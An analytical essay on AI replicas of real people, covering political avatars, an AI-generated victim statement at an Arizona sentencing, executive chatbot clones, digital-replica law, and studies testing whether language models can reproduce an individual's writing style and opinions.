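Takahiro Anno also used an avatar to campaign when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. AI Anno had learned his manifesto and answered questions around the clock on YouTube and by phone, according to *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*. This suits the delegate model, because anyone could check an answer against the manifesto without consulting Anno. But Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, recalls that callers could also update the platform in real time. If a caller persuaded the campaign to change a policy, the avatar should give a new answer, and evaluators should mainly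 check whether Anno accepted the change rather than whether the answer agrees with his earlier views. Anno won about 2.3% of the vote and entered Japan's upper house the following year.

### Speaking for the dead

The Arizona case tests the authority view more cleanly, because AI supplied only the face and the sound of the voice. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated Pelkey forgave Horcasitas, using words she had written. She told NPR that she had been struggling to write her own statement and kept hearing in her head what her brother would say (Michigan Public, 2025).

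The video did well by the standard of recognition. Pereira reported in *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing* (2025) that Pelkey's family and friends agreed it was a true representation of him. The judge said he loved it, and that the forgiveness seemed genuine and fit the character he had heard about that day. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the maximum and more than the prosecution had requested.

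In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The state had defended the video mainly on grounds of resemblance, arguing that Wales was close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and that the message was consistent with a statement he had written himself. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judges answered that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and Pelkey's own voice and opinions. The technology lawyer Brown explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026) that the video opened by saying AI had recreated him, but this didn't cure the false attribution.

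Gault reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026) that Wales is prepared to read the same script in person at the new hearing, which she says would be lawful. The original hearing also included Pelkey's own words, read aloud by his brother, and the judges did not object to the video's real footage of him. They objected that Wales's words appeared to come from Pelkey, her brother. If she reads them as her own account of what he would have said, the content stays the same and only the claimed speaker changes. This is good evidence that authority matters separately from content.

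But accuracy can still matter after this ruling. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that the court found the video unreliable. Nobody had offered the court a replica with a tested record of predicting Pelkey's opinions, and Pelkey hadn't left instructions for one, as people do for their property in a will. A court might treat a replica quite differently if it had been tested and the person had approved it before dying.

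### Officials and executives

It was harder to tell whose authority lay behind the words of PMX AI, a replica of Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The Straits Times' *Malaysia PM Anwar to debut an AI double* (2026) describes it as an initiative of Anwar's party, built by Zetrix AI. His office produced the launch video, which called the avatar "a digital extension of myself". Besides talking to voters, the avatar was meant to help people renew a driving licence, send them a payment link and confirm that the payment had gone through. A party can campaign for its leader but doesn't issue driving licences, so if the avatar wrongly confirmed a renewal, the driver might not know whether to blame Anwar, his party or the government.

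PMX AI went offline a day after its launch in July, while users were sharing its unusual replies (SoyaCincau, *PMX AI goes offline amid viral chatbot responses*, 2026). Later that month, Anwar said work on it was continuing (The Star, *Work still under way on PMX AI avatar*, 2026). It was still offline on 21 September, when *Error 404* (Kamarulzaman and Morden, 2026) reported questions about the agreement between the party and Zetrix.

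Jeremy Allaire's replica at Circle began as a writing assistant that helped him write drafts. According to The Straits Times, he was so impressed that he let it talk to his employees. This gave the model a different kind of authority without changing its fidelity, because its replies to employees went out under his name at once, whereas a draft committed him to nothing until he sent it.

Meta seems to be separating conversation from action. It is training a version of Mark Zuckerberg on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy so that employees can talk to it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) describes a separate "CEO agent" that handles tasks for him. The separation may not hold in practice, because an employee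 who hears from the replica that a project sounds good could reasonably take this as approval. Under the US legal doctrine of apparent authority, a human agent without actual permission can still bind an employer whose own conduct led others to believe the agent had it. Courts may have to decide how far the same reasoning applies to software.

Uber's "Dara AI", a replica of chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, avoids this difficulty because nobody has to treat its approval as his. Employees built it and use it to prepare for important presentations, according to HCAMag's *Meta is building an AI Mark Zuckerberg*. It is useful if it predicts his objections, so a fidelity score is the right test. This is the informational role that Pitkin allowed for resemblance.

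### What digital-replica laws protect

Most digital-replica laws in force protect how a person looks and sounds. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a voice as a sound that listeners can attribute to a particular individual. Since January 2025, California has required consent for digital replicas of dead personalities in many films and recordings. Another California law voids some contracts that let a digital replica do a performer's work, if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union.

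These laws don't protect writing style, and neither does copyright, which covers particular texts. Imitating somebody's prose wouldn't break a publicity law like Tennessee's, though using their name to sell a text bot might.

The law gives people some protection when words are attributed to them. France's criminal code covers AI-generated images and sound that represent a person's words without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. This provision does not cover a chatbot that only writes. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. The Conservative MP Alan Clark used it in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had published spoof diaries in his style. The column named its real author, but the High Court found that many readers would still be misled. A builder who published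 a replica's essays as the person's own could face a similar claim, though a short chat reply may not count as a literary work.

Data protection law may also help. The UK GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so an MP could argue that a chatbot's invented account of his views on Iraq breaches it, though only while he is alive.

Onwurah's proposed bill would go further and ban digital twins made without explicit consent, including those that simulate somebody's values and preferences. But it is a Ten Minute Rule bill, a type that rarely becomes law, and its outline suggests an exemption for people who have died, so it might not have covered the Pelkey video. The bill uses the UK GDPR's definition of consent, which requires consent to be specific and informed. A court applying that definition would have to decide whether someone can give informed consent to a replica of their opinions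 without knowing how often the replica gets them wrong.

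## Whether current models can write in an ordinary person's style

The law barely protects a person's writing style, so it matters how well a model can copy it. At first, researchers mostly had models imitate famous novelists, politicians and fictional characters, whose words are usually in the training data. Most people haven't published much, so to write as an ordinary person, a model has to work from whatever samples the builder supplies, which may be only five old emails.

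### Five samples and a summary

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could imitate the writing of 400 people: 150 Enron employees writing emails, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. The researchers held back half of each person's texts and had a model summarise each one. They then gave another model the summary and five random samples of the person's other writing, and asked it to write the text in that person's style. Six models released in 2024 or 2025 each wrote more than 40,000 texts this way.

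The researchers scored the results in several ways. A verification model judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author. An attribution model ranked everybody in the genre by how likely they were to have written it. Other software compared counted features, such as types of word and sentence structure, with the person's usual values, and the commercial detector GPTZero classified each text as human or machine. For four of the models, the researchers also repeated the test with the summary but no writing samples. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, the model that AI Mark used:

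| | Accepted as the same author, no samples | Accepted, five samples | Right author in the top five, no samples | Top five, five samples | Top five, genuine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | 93.4% | 95.2% | 85.8% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| **Emails** | 85.7% | 96.6% | 27.6% | 56.5% | 79.8% |
| **Forum posts** | 54.3% | 60.2% | 19.0% | 26.3% | 89.7% |
| **Blogs** | 8.2% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 38.5% | 95.5% |

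On news, the model passed verification 93% of the time without seeing any of the journalist's writing, and the five samples raised that by less than two points. Without samples, the model had no style to copy, so the verification model must have been responding largely to the subject. Journalists tend to cover their own beats, and each imitation described the same events as the original it was compared with.

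Samples helped more with emails, raising the share of cases in which the attribution model put the right employee in its top five from 27.6% to 56.5%. Guessing would have been right 3.3% of the time. Samples also helped with blogs, but the verification model still rejected more than 80% of the imitations. Wang, Tripto and colleagues conclude that models can approximate people's style in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. This conclusion overstates how well the models imitate news writing.

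The prompts in this kind of test can easily leak a person's style by accident. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) first used the opening sentence of a real blog post as the prompt. A judging model decided that half of the generated posts could be the blogger's, although the model that wrote them had no other information about the blogger. The share fell to 22% when neutral summaries replaced the opening sentences.

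Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave models between two and ten writing samples, and the number made little difference to the scores. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text gave worse results than choosing them at random. On emails, the right author appeared in the top five 36% of the time with same-subject samples and 69% with random ones. The researchers think samples from one subject show less of a person's range. This could be a problem for replicas like the one Wellyanto and colleagues built, which retrieves old messages by similarity of meaning. A builder might do better to retrieve some messages for their content and pick others at random for their style.

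Even the imitations that passed as the right person's writing often failed to pass as human. The AI detector GPTZero classified at least 99% of the genuine texts as human, but only 14% of GPT-4o mini's emails and less than 1% of its texts in the other genres. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, with 54% of its emails classified as human. The researchers suspect that GPTZero is especially good at detecting OpenAI's models, so the comparison between companies may not mean much.

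### Elaborate prompts

These prompts may have been too simple. Zeng and Nini tried four kinds of prompt on GPT-4o, using emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60. In each genre, they took one text by someone who was not a target and had the model rewrite it in each target's style. The subject matter therefore never came from the target, which removes the main weakness of the news results.

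The simplest prompt was a single sentence telling the model to make the text look as if the samples' author had written it. In another condition, GPT-4o wrote its own detailed instructions and then followed them. A third prompt told it to act as an expert mimic and gave it a checklist that included punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and spelling mistakes. In the most elaborate method, the model drafted three plans, voted on the best one, wrote five versions and voted again.

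None of the prompts worked, and none did consistently better than the single sentence. On average, a different author was favoured by nearly all of the six verification methods, which included LambdaG, the impostors method, LUAR and STAR. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. The least decisive method was AdHominem, a neural network whose likelihood ratios stayed close to 1.

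Part of the explanation is that GPT-4o's wording was less repetitive than people's. To measure this, Zeng and Nini cut all the texts to the same length and compressed them, as in zipping a file. Repetitive text compresses well, and the people's own writing shrank more than the imitations. One of the six methods, n-gram tracing, depends on habitual phrases because it compares texts by the short runs of characters they share. It rejected the imitated emails 40% more often than emails by the wrong human. LUAR rejected them 69% more often.

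A replica can therefore produce individual sentences that its person might have written and still be unlike the person over a page. The experiment has two limits, though. The researchers left GPT-4o's randomness at its default setting, and a lower setting might have produced more repetition. They also used only one source text per genre, so any peculiarity of that text would have affected every imitation.

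Sawant got a similar result from 50 bloggers and the open-weights model Qwen 3. Measured by LUAR, where a higher number means more similar, the averages were:

| | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| **Real posts by the same blogger** | 0.756 |
| **Real posts by different bloggers** | 0.626 |
| **Generated and real posts, five samples in the prompt** | 0.508 |
| **Generated and real posts, no information about the blogger** | 0.484 |
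| **Generated posts imitating different bloggers** | 0.858 |

The imitations resembled their targets less than two randomly chosen bloggers resemble each other. They also resembled each other more than two sets of posts by the same real person do. The model did adjust its writing to the samples, since LUAR could usually identify whether two generated posts imitated the same blogger, though each blogger's recurring topics may explain some of that accuracy. Format may explain some of the difference between the imitations and the real posts, since the bloggers wrote whatever they liked and the model wrote two or three paragraphs on request.

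In one of Sawant's methods, the model described the blogger's style in a detailed profile and then wrote from the profile alone. A judging model looked for five of the blogger's typical traits in each post and found 54% of them in these imitations and 43% in the blogger's real posts. A replica that shows more of a person's traits than the person does is probably a caricature. The method had no such advantage when scored with LUAR, which is one reason to distrust the judge. Another is that the judge listed largely different traits when asked about the same blogger again.

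### Amazon reviewers, step by step

None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2025. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models from that period on Amazon product reviews. The study started with 2,144 people who had each written at least six reviews. It used LUAR to measure how far apart two reviews were, so a lower number here means they are more similar. Two reviews by the same person were 0.1967 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.3713 apart. The threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair was 0.2648.

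They then selected the 100 most consistent reviewers, all of whose reviews lay within that threshold of one another. For each person, the test worked like this:

1. Split six of the person's reviews at random into two groups of three, which makes about 2,100 words per group.
2. Choose a product category that none of the three reviews in a group covers.
3. Put the three reviews in a prompt and have the model write a new review in that category, 600 to 900 words long.
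4. Trim the result to the length of the genuine reviews and measure its distance from the three in the prompt.
5. Count the imitation as successful if the distance is below 0.2648.

The experiment used a simple prompt, which only told the model to learn the person's style, and a detailed one, which mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary and tone and forbade copying. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

| | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, detailed prompt | Successful imitations |
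|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.3052 | 0.2955 | 32.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.3845 | 0.3695 | 2.5% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0.4470 | 0.5323 | 1.5% |
| **GPT 5.2** | 0.4484 | 0.4495 | 0% |
| **GPT 5.2 Pro** | 0.4661 | 0.4505 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek 3.2** | 0.4874 | 0.4797 | 0% |

Claude's reviews were about as far from their targets as a stranger's review would be, and the four models ranked below it were even farther. Detailed instructions made little difference except to Grok, which did much worse with them. Gemini seems to imitate much better than the others, with nearly a third of its reviews accepted.

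### Copying that looks like style

Gemini got much of that result by copying. Gupta and Ishihara compared each generated review, sentence by sentence, with the three reviews in its prompt. They found 743 exact matches in Gemini's 200 reviews from the simple prompt and 690 in the 200 from the prompt that forbade copying, or more than three per review in each case. No other model had more than 47 under either prompt. To see how often people repeat themselves, the researchers also compared each reviewer's two groups of genuine reviews and found 58 exact matches across all 100 people.

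They also looked for near-copies by comparing the three-word sequences in each pair of sentences. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini produced "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The original contains seven three-word sequences and the imitation eight. Of the ten different sequences, five are in both, from "to implement it" to "the hard part", so the overlap is 5 / 10 = 0.5. For each reviewer, the researchers took the highest overlap between any two sentences, then averaged these figures. The average was 0.33 between people's own reviews and above 0.9 for Gemini.

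LUAR can't distinguish copying from imitation, because a copied sentence is in the person's style. Copying can therefore raise a replica's voice score while attributing to the person an opinion they don't hold. For example, Gemini reused the sentence "happy with this purchase I would buy this again" to recommend a product the reviewer had never reviewed.

Gemini may still have learned something about style despite the overlap. A tester could check by deleting the copied sentences and measuring the distance again on the remaining text. Until somebody does that, 32.5% is an upper limit on how often Gemini imitated these people's style well enough to pass, and the true figure could be much lower.

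A model should repeat a person's sentences about as often as the person does, a rate that a tester can measure from two separate batches of their writing. Most people have stock phrases, and a model that avoids them loses part of the person's voice. GPT 5.2 reused only two or three sentences under each prompt, far fewer than the reviewers themselves reused. When the detailed prompt told Grok not to copy, its exact matches fell from 38 to 2 and its reviews moved farther from their targets.

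Fine-tuning can produce the same false success. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 30 classic authors and had it write passages with specified content. Six classifiers then guessed the author. EDITORS, their method, tries to stop the model from learning an author's subjects along with the style:

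1. A model rewrites the author's passages as plain statements of fact.
2. The researchers fine-tune a temporary version of Llama on those statements, and find the directions in its internal calculations that this training affects most.
3. They block those directions and fine-tune a fresh version on the original passages, so that it has to rely more on the way the author writes.

They also tried starting the final version with a short period of ordinary training on the author's passages. The two versions did about equally well on style, with classifiers recognising the intended author 54% of the time with the extra training and 55% without. But the extra training raised the overlap with the author's own texts from 27 to 46 on a 100-point scale, and lowered the score for including the requested content from 68 to 39.

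ASTRAPOP, a rival method, produced passages in which the classifiers recognised the right author 46% of the time, but it scored under 4 out of 100 for including the requested content. The longest stretch of text it copied was 1,934 characters.

### Consistent writers and distinctive ones

Gupta and Ishihara found no sign that reviewers with unusual styles were easier to imitate. The distance between a reviewer's style and those of the nearest other reviewers had no significant relationship with how well any of the six models imitated that reviewer.

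Consistency was a much better predictor. The more alike a person's own reviews were, the closer the imitations came, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.66 for five of the models and a weaker, not quite significant correlation of about 0.23 for DeepSeek. Part of this effect is geometric, because when a person's reviews are scattered, even an excellent imitation will be far from several of them. A builder could still use the finding by drawing all the samples from one kind of relationship instead of mixing messages to a boss with messages to a brother.

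The success rates would probably be lower for a typical reviewer, because these 100 reviewers were the most consistent of 2,144 and so gave the models unusually favourable material.

The models still had detectable habits of their own when they imitated reviewers. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to tell whether a review came from a person or from one of the six models, and if so which one. Using only counts of words and two-word phrases, it was right about 87% of the time and recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. It did worst on Gemini, identifying fewer than 74% of its reviews and most often mistaking the rest for human writing, as one would expect from a model that reuses human sentences.

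Some of that accuracy may have little to do with style. The classifier's most useful features include "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, most likely because the software counted straight and curly apostrophes as different characters and the sources differed in which they used. A builder could remove that clue with a single search-and-replace. The classifier would probably still do well without it, since other useful features included ordinary words such as "Compared", typical of Grok, and "great", typical of people. But anyone testing a replica should standardise the punctuation marks first, unless the person's choice of apostrophe is itself a habit worth copying.

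All of these results come from people who made no special effort to evade detection. Gupta and Ishihara cite other research in which deliberate attacks fooled verification methods.

### Fine-tuning on published authors

The strongest evidence that a model can copy an individual's style comes from imitations of novelists. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers and three models received the same instructions: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of a passage of up to 450 words. Judges saw a real passage by the author beside one human and one machine imitation, and chose the imitation that better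 captured the style, without knowing which was the machine's. The judges were 516 college-educated readers and, as experts, the hired writers, who never judged their own work.

When the models were only prompted, the experts clearly favoured the human imitators. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. The general readers had no significant preference on style.

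The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe what happened in each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the passages. This reversed the result on style, with experts now choosing the model's writing in 74% of comparisons and general readers choosing it in 80%.

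In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, experts chose the machine's writing over the human's 74% of the time, or about three wins for every loss. The study reports this preference as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human: (0.74 / 0.26) / (0.26 / 0.74) ≈ 8.1. The experts agreed with one another moderately well and the general readers much less, so the experts' 74% is the better evidence about style.

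Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Prompted passages contained more clichés, which partly explained why experts disliked them, and fine-tuning largely eliminated this effect. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81.

Copying is an even greater worry here than with the Amazon reviews, because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can reproduce long stretches of published books. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the passages that the imitations were based on out of the training data, and found no text in the imitations copied verbatim from that data. The imitations' overlap with the authors' real passages was also low, between 0.16 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned models'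 success is therefore much better evidence of learned style than Gemini's was.

This is still not evidence that anyone would mistake the model for Atwood. The model was compared with other imitators, and an expert who finds one imitation closer to the author may think that neither is very close. A fidelity test would have compared the model's passage with an unfamiliar one by the author, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues did with Daniel Dennett's answers.

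The amount of training text made almost no difference to how often judges preferred the machine's writing. But the training costs imply roughly one to eleven million tokens per author, so we can't infer whether this would hold for people who have written far less, such as fifty thousand tokens.

### Fine-tuning on private writers

Wang, Lau and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison, because they also tried their method on ten ordinary bloggers:

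| | 30 classic authors | 10 bloggers |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing** | 3.3% | 10% |
| **Ordinary fine-tuning** | 44% | 22% |
| **Fine-tuning with EDITORS** | 55% | 38% |
| **Genuine writing, one of the classifiers** | 82% | 96% |

The percentages show how often classifiers picked the right author. They did so less often for imitations of the bloggers than for imitations of the literary authors, even though they had only ten names to choose from instead of thirty. This can't be because the bloggers' styles were harder to recognise, since one classifier identified 96% of their genuine posts and only 82% of the genuine literary passages.

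Fame probably accounts for some of the gap. The classic authors' books are almost certainly in Llama's original training data, so fine-tuning may partly have brought out a style the model could already produce. Blog posts are also messier than edited prose. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and ten bloggers are a small sample.

Results were worse for a more private person. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) tried to restore one academic's style to AI-edited text. Three models paraphrased 487 paragraphs from the academic's papers, and Chakravorty trained four small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. On held-out paragraphs, a classifier gave the restored text only a 0.51 to 0.53 probability of being the academic's writing rather than an AI paraphrase. Sentence length, punctuation and similar features barely moved toward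 the academic's usual values.

Five language models acting as judges rated the text 22% less AI-like than the paraphrases. Prose that sounds less like a chatbot can seem more personal even when it is no closer to the person's own style, so a builder could easily mistake this result for success. Chakravorty treats sounding less like AI and sounding like the person as separate goals, and claims progress mainly on the first. The larger models did no better than the smallest on the overall score. Some of the papers had co-authors, so the training text may not have contained one consistent style to learn.

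Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned replicas of private people did better with friends, who were judging only whether their chat partner was human.

### What a builder can expect

Builders shouldn't expect prompting alone to produce a replica of an ordinary person that passes an authorship test controlling for subject and copying. Several research groups found this independently, with different models, genres and prompts. The result applies to particular models, though, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since superseded GPT-4o, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a replica that runs on a newer model needs a new test. A more capable model won't necessarily be a better mimic, since GPT 5.2 Pro passed no more often than GPT 5.2.

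Fine-tuning clearly works better than prompting for published authors, at least well enough to beat skilled human imitators. In chat, it also improves on prompting for private people, but none of these studies combined a large model, a private person's full archive, a check for copying and an authorship test on the output. That experiment would be fairly cheap, and anyone selling replicas of private people ought to have run it.

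Sewards is between the two groups. His speeches are public, so a model may already have learned from some of them, but his letters to constituents are mostly private. A replica might therefore sound more like him in a speech than in a reply to a constituent.

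## Whether sounding like a person is evidence of holding their views

A constituent who gets a letter in Mark Sewards's usual style can reasonably assume that it contains his opinions, because the style suggests that he wrote it and people usually mean what they write. This reasoning fails for a replica because a model wrote the reply, however much it sounds like him. Any link between the replica's voice and the views it expresses has to come from how its builder made it.

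A model that sounds like a person may be more likely to hold their views, partly because evidence of both often comes from the same archive. A builder with ten years of someone's messages has better evidence of both than a builder with five emails. Some wording also expresses an opinion, such as calling the estate tax a "death tax".

The main reason for doubt is that a good authorship test deliberately ignores content. Testers mask the topical words or use a network trained to disregard them. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) describes one such network, StyleDistance, which was trained on pairs of near-paraphrases to respond to how a text is written rather than what it means. A perfect measure of this kind would accept a message written in Sewards's style even if it opposed everything he has campaigned for.

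Most experiments on imitating style don't show whether a model that sounds like a person also represents their views either, because they give the model the content. In the experiment by Wang, Tripto and colleagues, for example, the model gets a summary of the original text, so it doesn't have to infer what the person thinks.

### The Individual Turing Test

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of fidelity on one volunteer, whose private messages supplied 12,151 conversations. They built five replicas on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. One was only fine-tuned. Two looked up old messages instead, one by ordinary retrieval and the other through a memory system called A-Mem. The last two combined fine-tuning with one look-up method each.

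Thirty of the prompts were daily chat, such as "What news did you see recently?", and another 30 asked for personal opinions, such as whether the volunteer cared more about facts or opinions in the news. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply mixed with the replicas' replies and ranked them all by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile covering work, education and demographics.

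The friends ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any replica's, including that of the best replica, which combined fine-tuning with A-Mem (p ≈ 0.006). The strangers significantly preferred the replies of the A-Mem replica without fine-tuning to the volunteer's own. The strangers were evidently judging how plausible a reply sounded in general, so testing a replica on people who have never met its person can be misleading.

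Among the replicas, the friends preferred retrieval with fine-tuning to retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons, and to fine-tuning alone in 61%. The evidence for this overall ranking is stronger than the evidence for Guo and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning supplies the style and retrieval the substance. That claim rests mainly on a chart that splits the judges' first choices by type of prompt, and a few sample replies, with no statistical test of the split.

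They also point out that the replicas without fine-tuning reproduced more of the words in the volunteer's real replies (29% to 36%, against 21% for fine-tuning alone). But those replicas tended to write longer replies, which will contain more of anybody's words. Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model lowered the figure to 17%, though one would expect it to rise if it measured how well retrieval preserves opinions.

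A bigger problem is that the study didn't score whether the opinions were right. One prompt asked whether the volunteer was more drawn to big cities or to the slower pace of small ones:

| | Reply, in brief | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **The volunteer** | Big cities, because you meet all kinds of people | |
| **A-Mem and fine-tuning** | Small cities are too slow for me | 2.33 |
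| **Retrieval and fine-tuning** | Probably the opportunities in big cities | 3.17 |
| **Fine-tuning alone** | Tough one, both have their appeal, what about you? | 3.33 |
| **Retrieval alone** | Envies the opportunities, but competition is intense too | 3.50 |
| **A-Mem alone** | Leans towards big cities, but sometimes wants quiet | 3.67 |

The judges ranked the fine-tuned replica, which took no position, above a replica that leaned toward the person's actual view but was wordier. The difference is small and comes from a single question, but we would expect it if friends rewarded voice more than views. It also fits Wellyanto and colleagues' finding that friends rarely mention values or preferences when they explain how they recognised somebody.

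The replicas' answers about film preferences raise the same doubt. The fine-tuned replica's answer was mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval replica's was action and fantasy, and the combined replica's was mostly science fiction. One person could like all of these, but Guo and colleagues don't report the volunteer's own answer. A reply that names *The Lord of the Rings* sounds well informed even if the volunteer wouldn't have named it.

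The study is also small. Its significance tests treat each ranking as independent, although the same few friends made all of them, so the published probabilities understate the uncertainty. The replicas used a 7-billion-parameter model and received at most five retrieved memories per reply, and far more capable models are available in late 2026. The result is decent evidence that friends could tell this volunteer from these replicas. The division between style and substance is a plausible hypothesis that needs testing on more people.

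### TwinVoice

TwinVoice, a set of tests by Du and colleagues, covers many more people. It has 2,000 items from Chinese microblogs, 2,500 from the messaging app Telegram and 1,187 lines of dialogue from eight novels. In each item, a model reads some of a person's or character's earlier words and a new message or scene. In the multiple-choice task, it picks the real reply from four options. In the generation task, it writes its own reply, and GPT-5 picks which of four options best matches it. The model succeeds if GPT-5 picks the real reply. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

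| | GPT-5, multiple choice | Claude Sonnet 4, multiple choice | GPT-5, generation | Claude Sonnet 4, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microblogs** | 46.9% | 53.9% | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| **Telegram** | 77.4% | 84.4% | 54.0% | 52.9% |
| **Novels** | 89.4% | 90.2% | 52.9% | 53.4% |
| **Average** | 71.2% | 76.2% | 48.5% | 47.9% |

The wrong options probably explain part of the high multiple-choice scores. For the microblogs, the wrong options were real replies by other users. For Telegram, Du and colleagues say they used GPT-5 to write them, although elsewhere they describe these options as real messages. Language models also wrote the wrong options for the novels. A model could therefore do well on Telegram and the novels by spotting the one reply that a human wrote, and both models did score much higher there. The microblog scores are the most trustworthy, but they may also be too high,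 because Du and colleagues selected items in which the real reply resembled the user's history more than the wrong options did.

GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, although it helped to write and judge the test. Du and colleagues compared its judgments with those of three human annotators on 50 items for each kind of judgment, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This suggests that its judging had no gross errors, but 50 items are too few to rule out a modest preference for its own style.

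The human baseline is just as small. The three annotators answered 50 of the microblog questions and were right 64% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 33 questions, and GPT-5 was right on 30. Du and colleagues write that models remain considerably below the human baseline, but a three-question difference is weak evidence for that. GPT-5's 60% on this sample was also well above its 46.9% on the full set, so either the sample was easier than the rest or GPT-5 did better on it by chance.

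The TwinVoice paper is inconsistent about how well models reproduce opinions, one of the six capabilities it covers. Its analysis lists opinion consistency among the models' strengths, but its conclusion lists opinion stability among their failures. The tables don't resolve this because the scores for each capability appear only in charts. The analysis is probably more reliable, since it discusses those charts directly.

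Even if models do well on opinion items, it isn't clear how much that shows about whether they represent a person's views. GPT-5 labelled an item as a test of opinion when the real reply repeated an opinion from the person's history, so the model being tested had usually read that opinion already. It got credit for choosing the real reply, whatever clue it had used. In one of the paper's examples, a user had watched a show for a particular actor and praised his acting. In the real reply, the user says they watched another show for an actress whose acting keeps improving. Du and colleagues count this as a consistent opinion, but it could equally be a habit of phrasing, and a model that recognised the phrasing would still have been credited with matching the user's views.

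GPT-5 also gave each generated reply a single score from 1 to 5 for opinion, logic and style. Its instructions were to give a 2 to a reply that distorts the person's opinion, and also to one that has the right opinion but an entirely mismatched style. Replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged about 2.1, which indicates frequent serious failures but doesn't show whether the voice or the views need work.

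### Four texts that separate voice from views

To find out what a measure responds to, a tester can vary voice and views independently. Take an invented person, Maya, who opposes a plan to build flats on the local car park. She doesn't use capitals, likes semicolons and often ends with "but there we are". The tester prepares four texts:

| | Maya's style | Neutral style |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya's view** | honestly i'm against it; where's everyone going to park? but there we are | I oppose the flats, because residents need somewhere to park. |
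| **The opposite view** | honestly i'm for it; where's everyone going to live? but there we are | I support the flats, because residents need somewhere to live. |

After masking, the two texts in Maya's style differ by a single word, "against" or "for". An authorship test would give them almost the same score. A good measure of each kind should give these results:

| | Style score | Stance score | Friend who knows her view | Friend who doesn't | TwinVoice's 1-to-5 mark |
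|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Her view, her style** | Pass | Match | Accepts | Accepts | 5 |
| **Her view, neutral style** | Fail | Match | Hesitates | Rejects | 2 or 3 |
| **Opposite view, her style** | Pass | No match | Hesitates | Accepts | 1 |
| **Opposite view, neutral style** | Fail | No match | Rejects | Rejects | 1 |

The most worrying text is one that expresses the opposite of Maya's view in her style. It passes the style score, and a friend who has never discussed the car park with her would also accept it as hers. It fails the stance score, but a replica that expressed her view in the style of a council press release would pass. It also fails on TwinVoice's mark, which does not distinguish it from a text that gets both her view and her style wrong.

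Real judges' responses to the four texts can also show how much voice and views each affect acceptance. Suppose friends accept Maya's view 90% of the time in her own style and 40% in a neutral style, and accept the opposite view 70% of the time in her style and 10% in a neutral style. Her style then raises acceptance by an average of 55 points (50 for her view and 60 for the opposite view), while her view raises it by an average of 25 (20 in her style and 30 in a neutral style). These friends would be giving voice more than twice the weight of views, so a tester shouldn't use their approval as evidence about her opinions.

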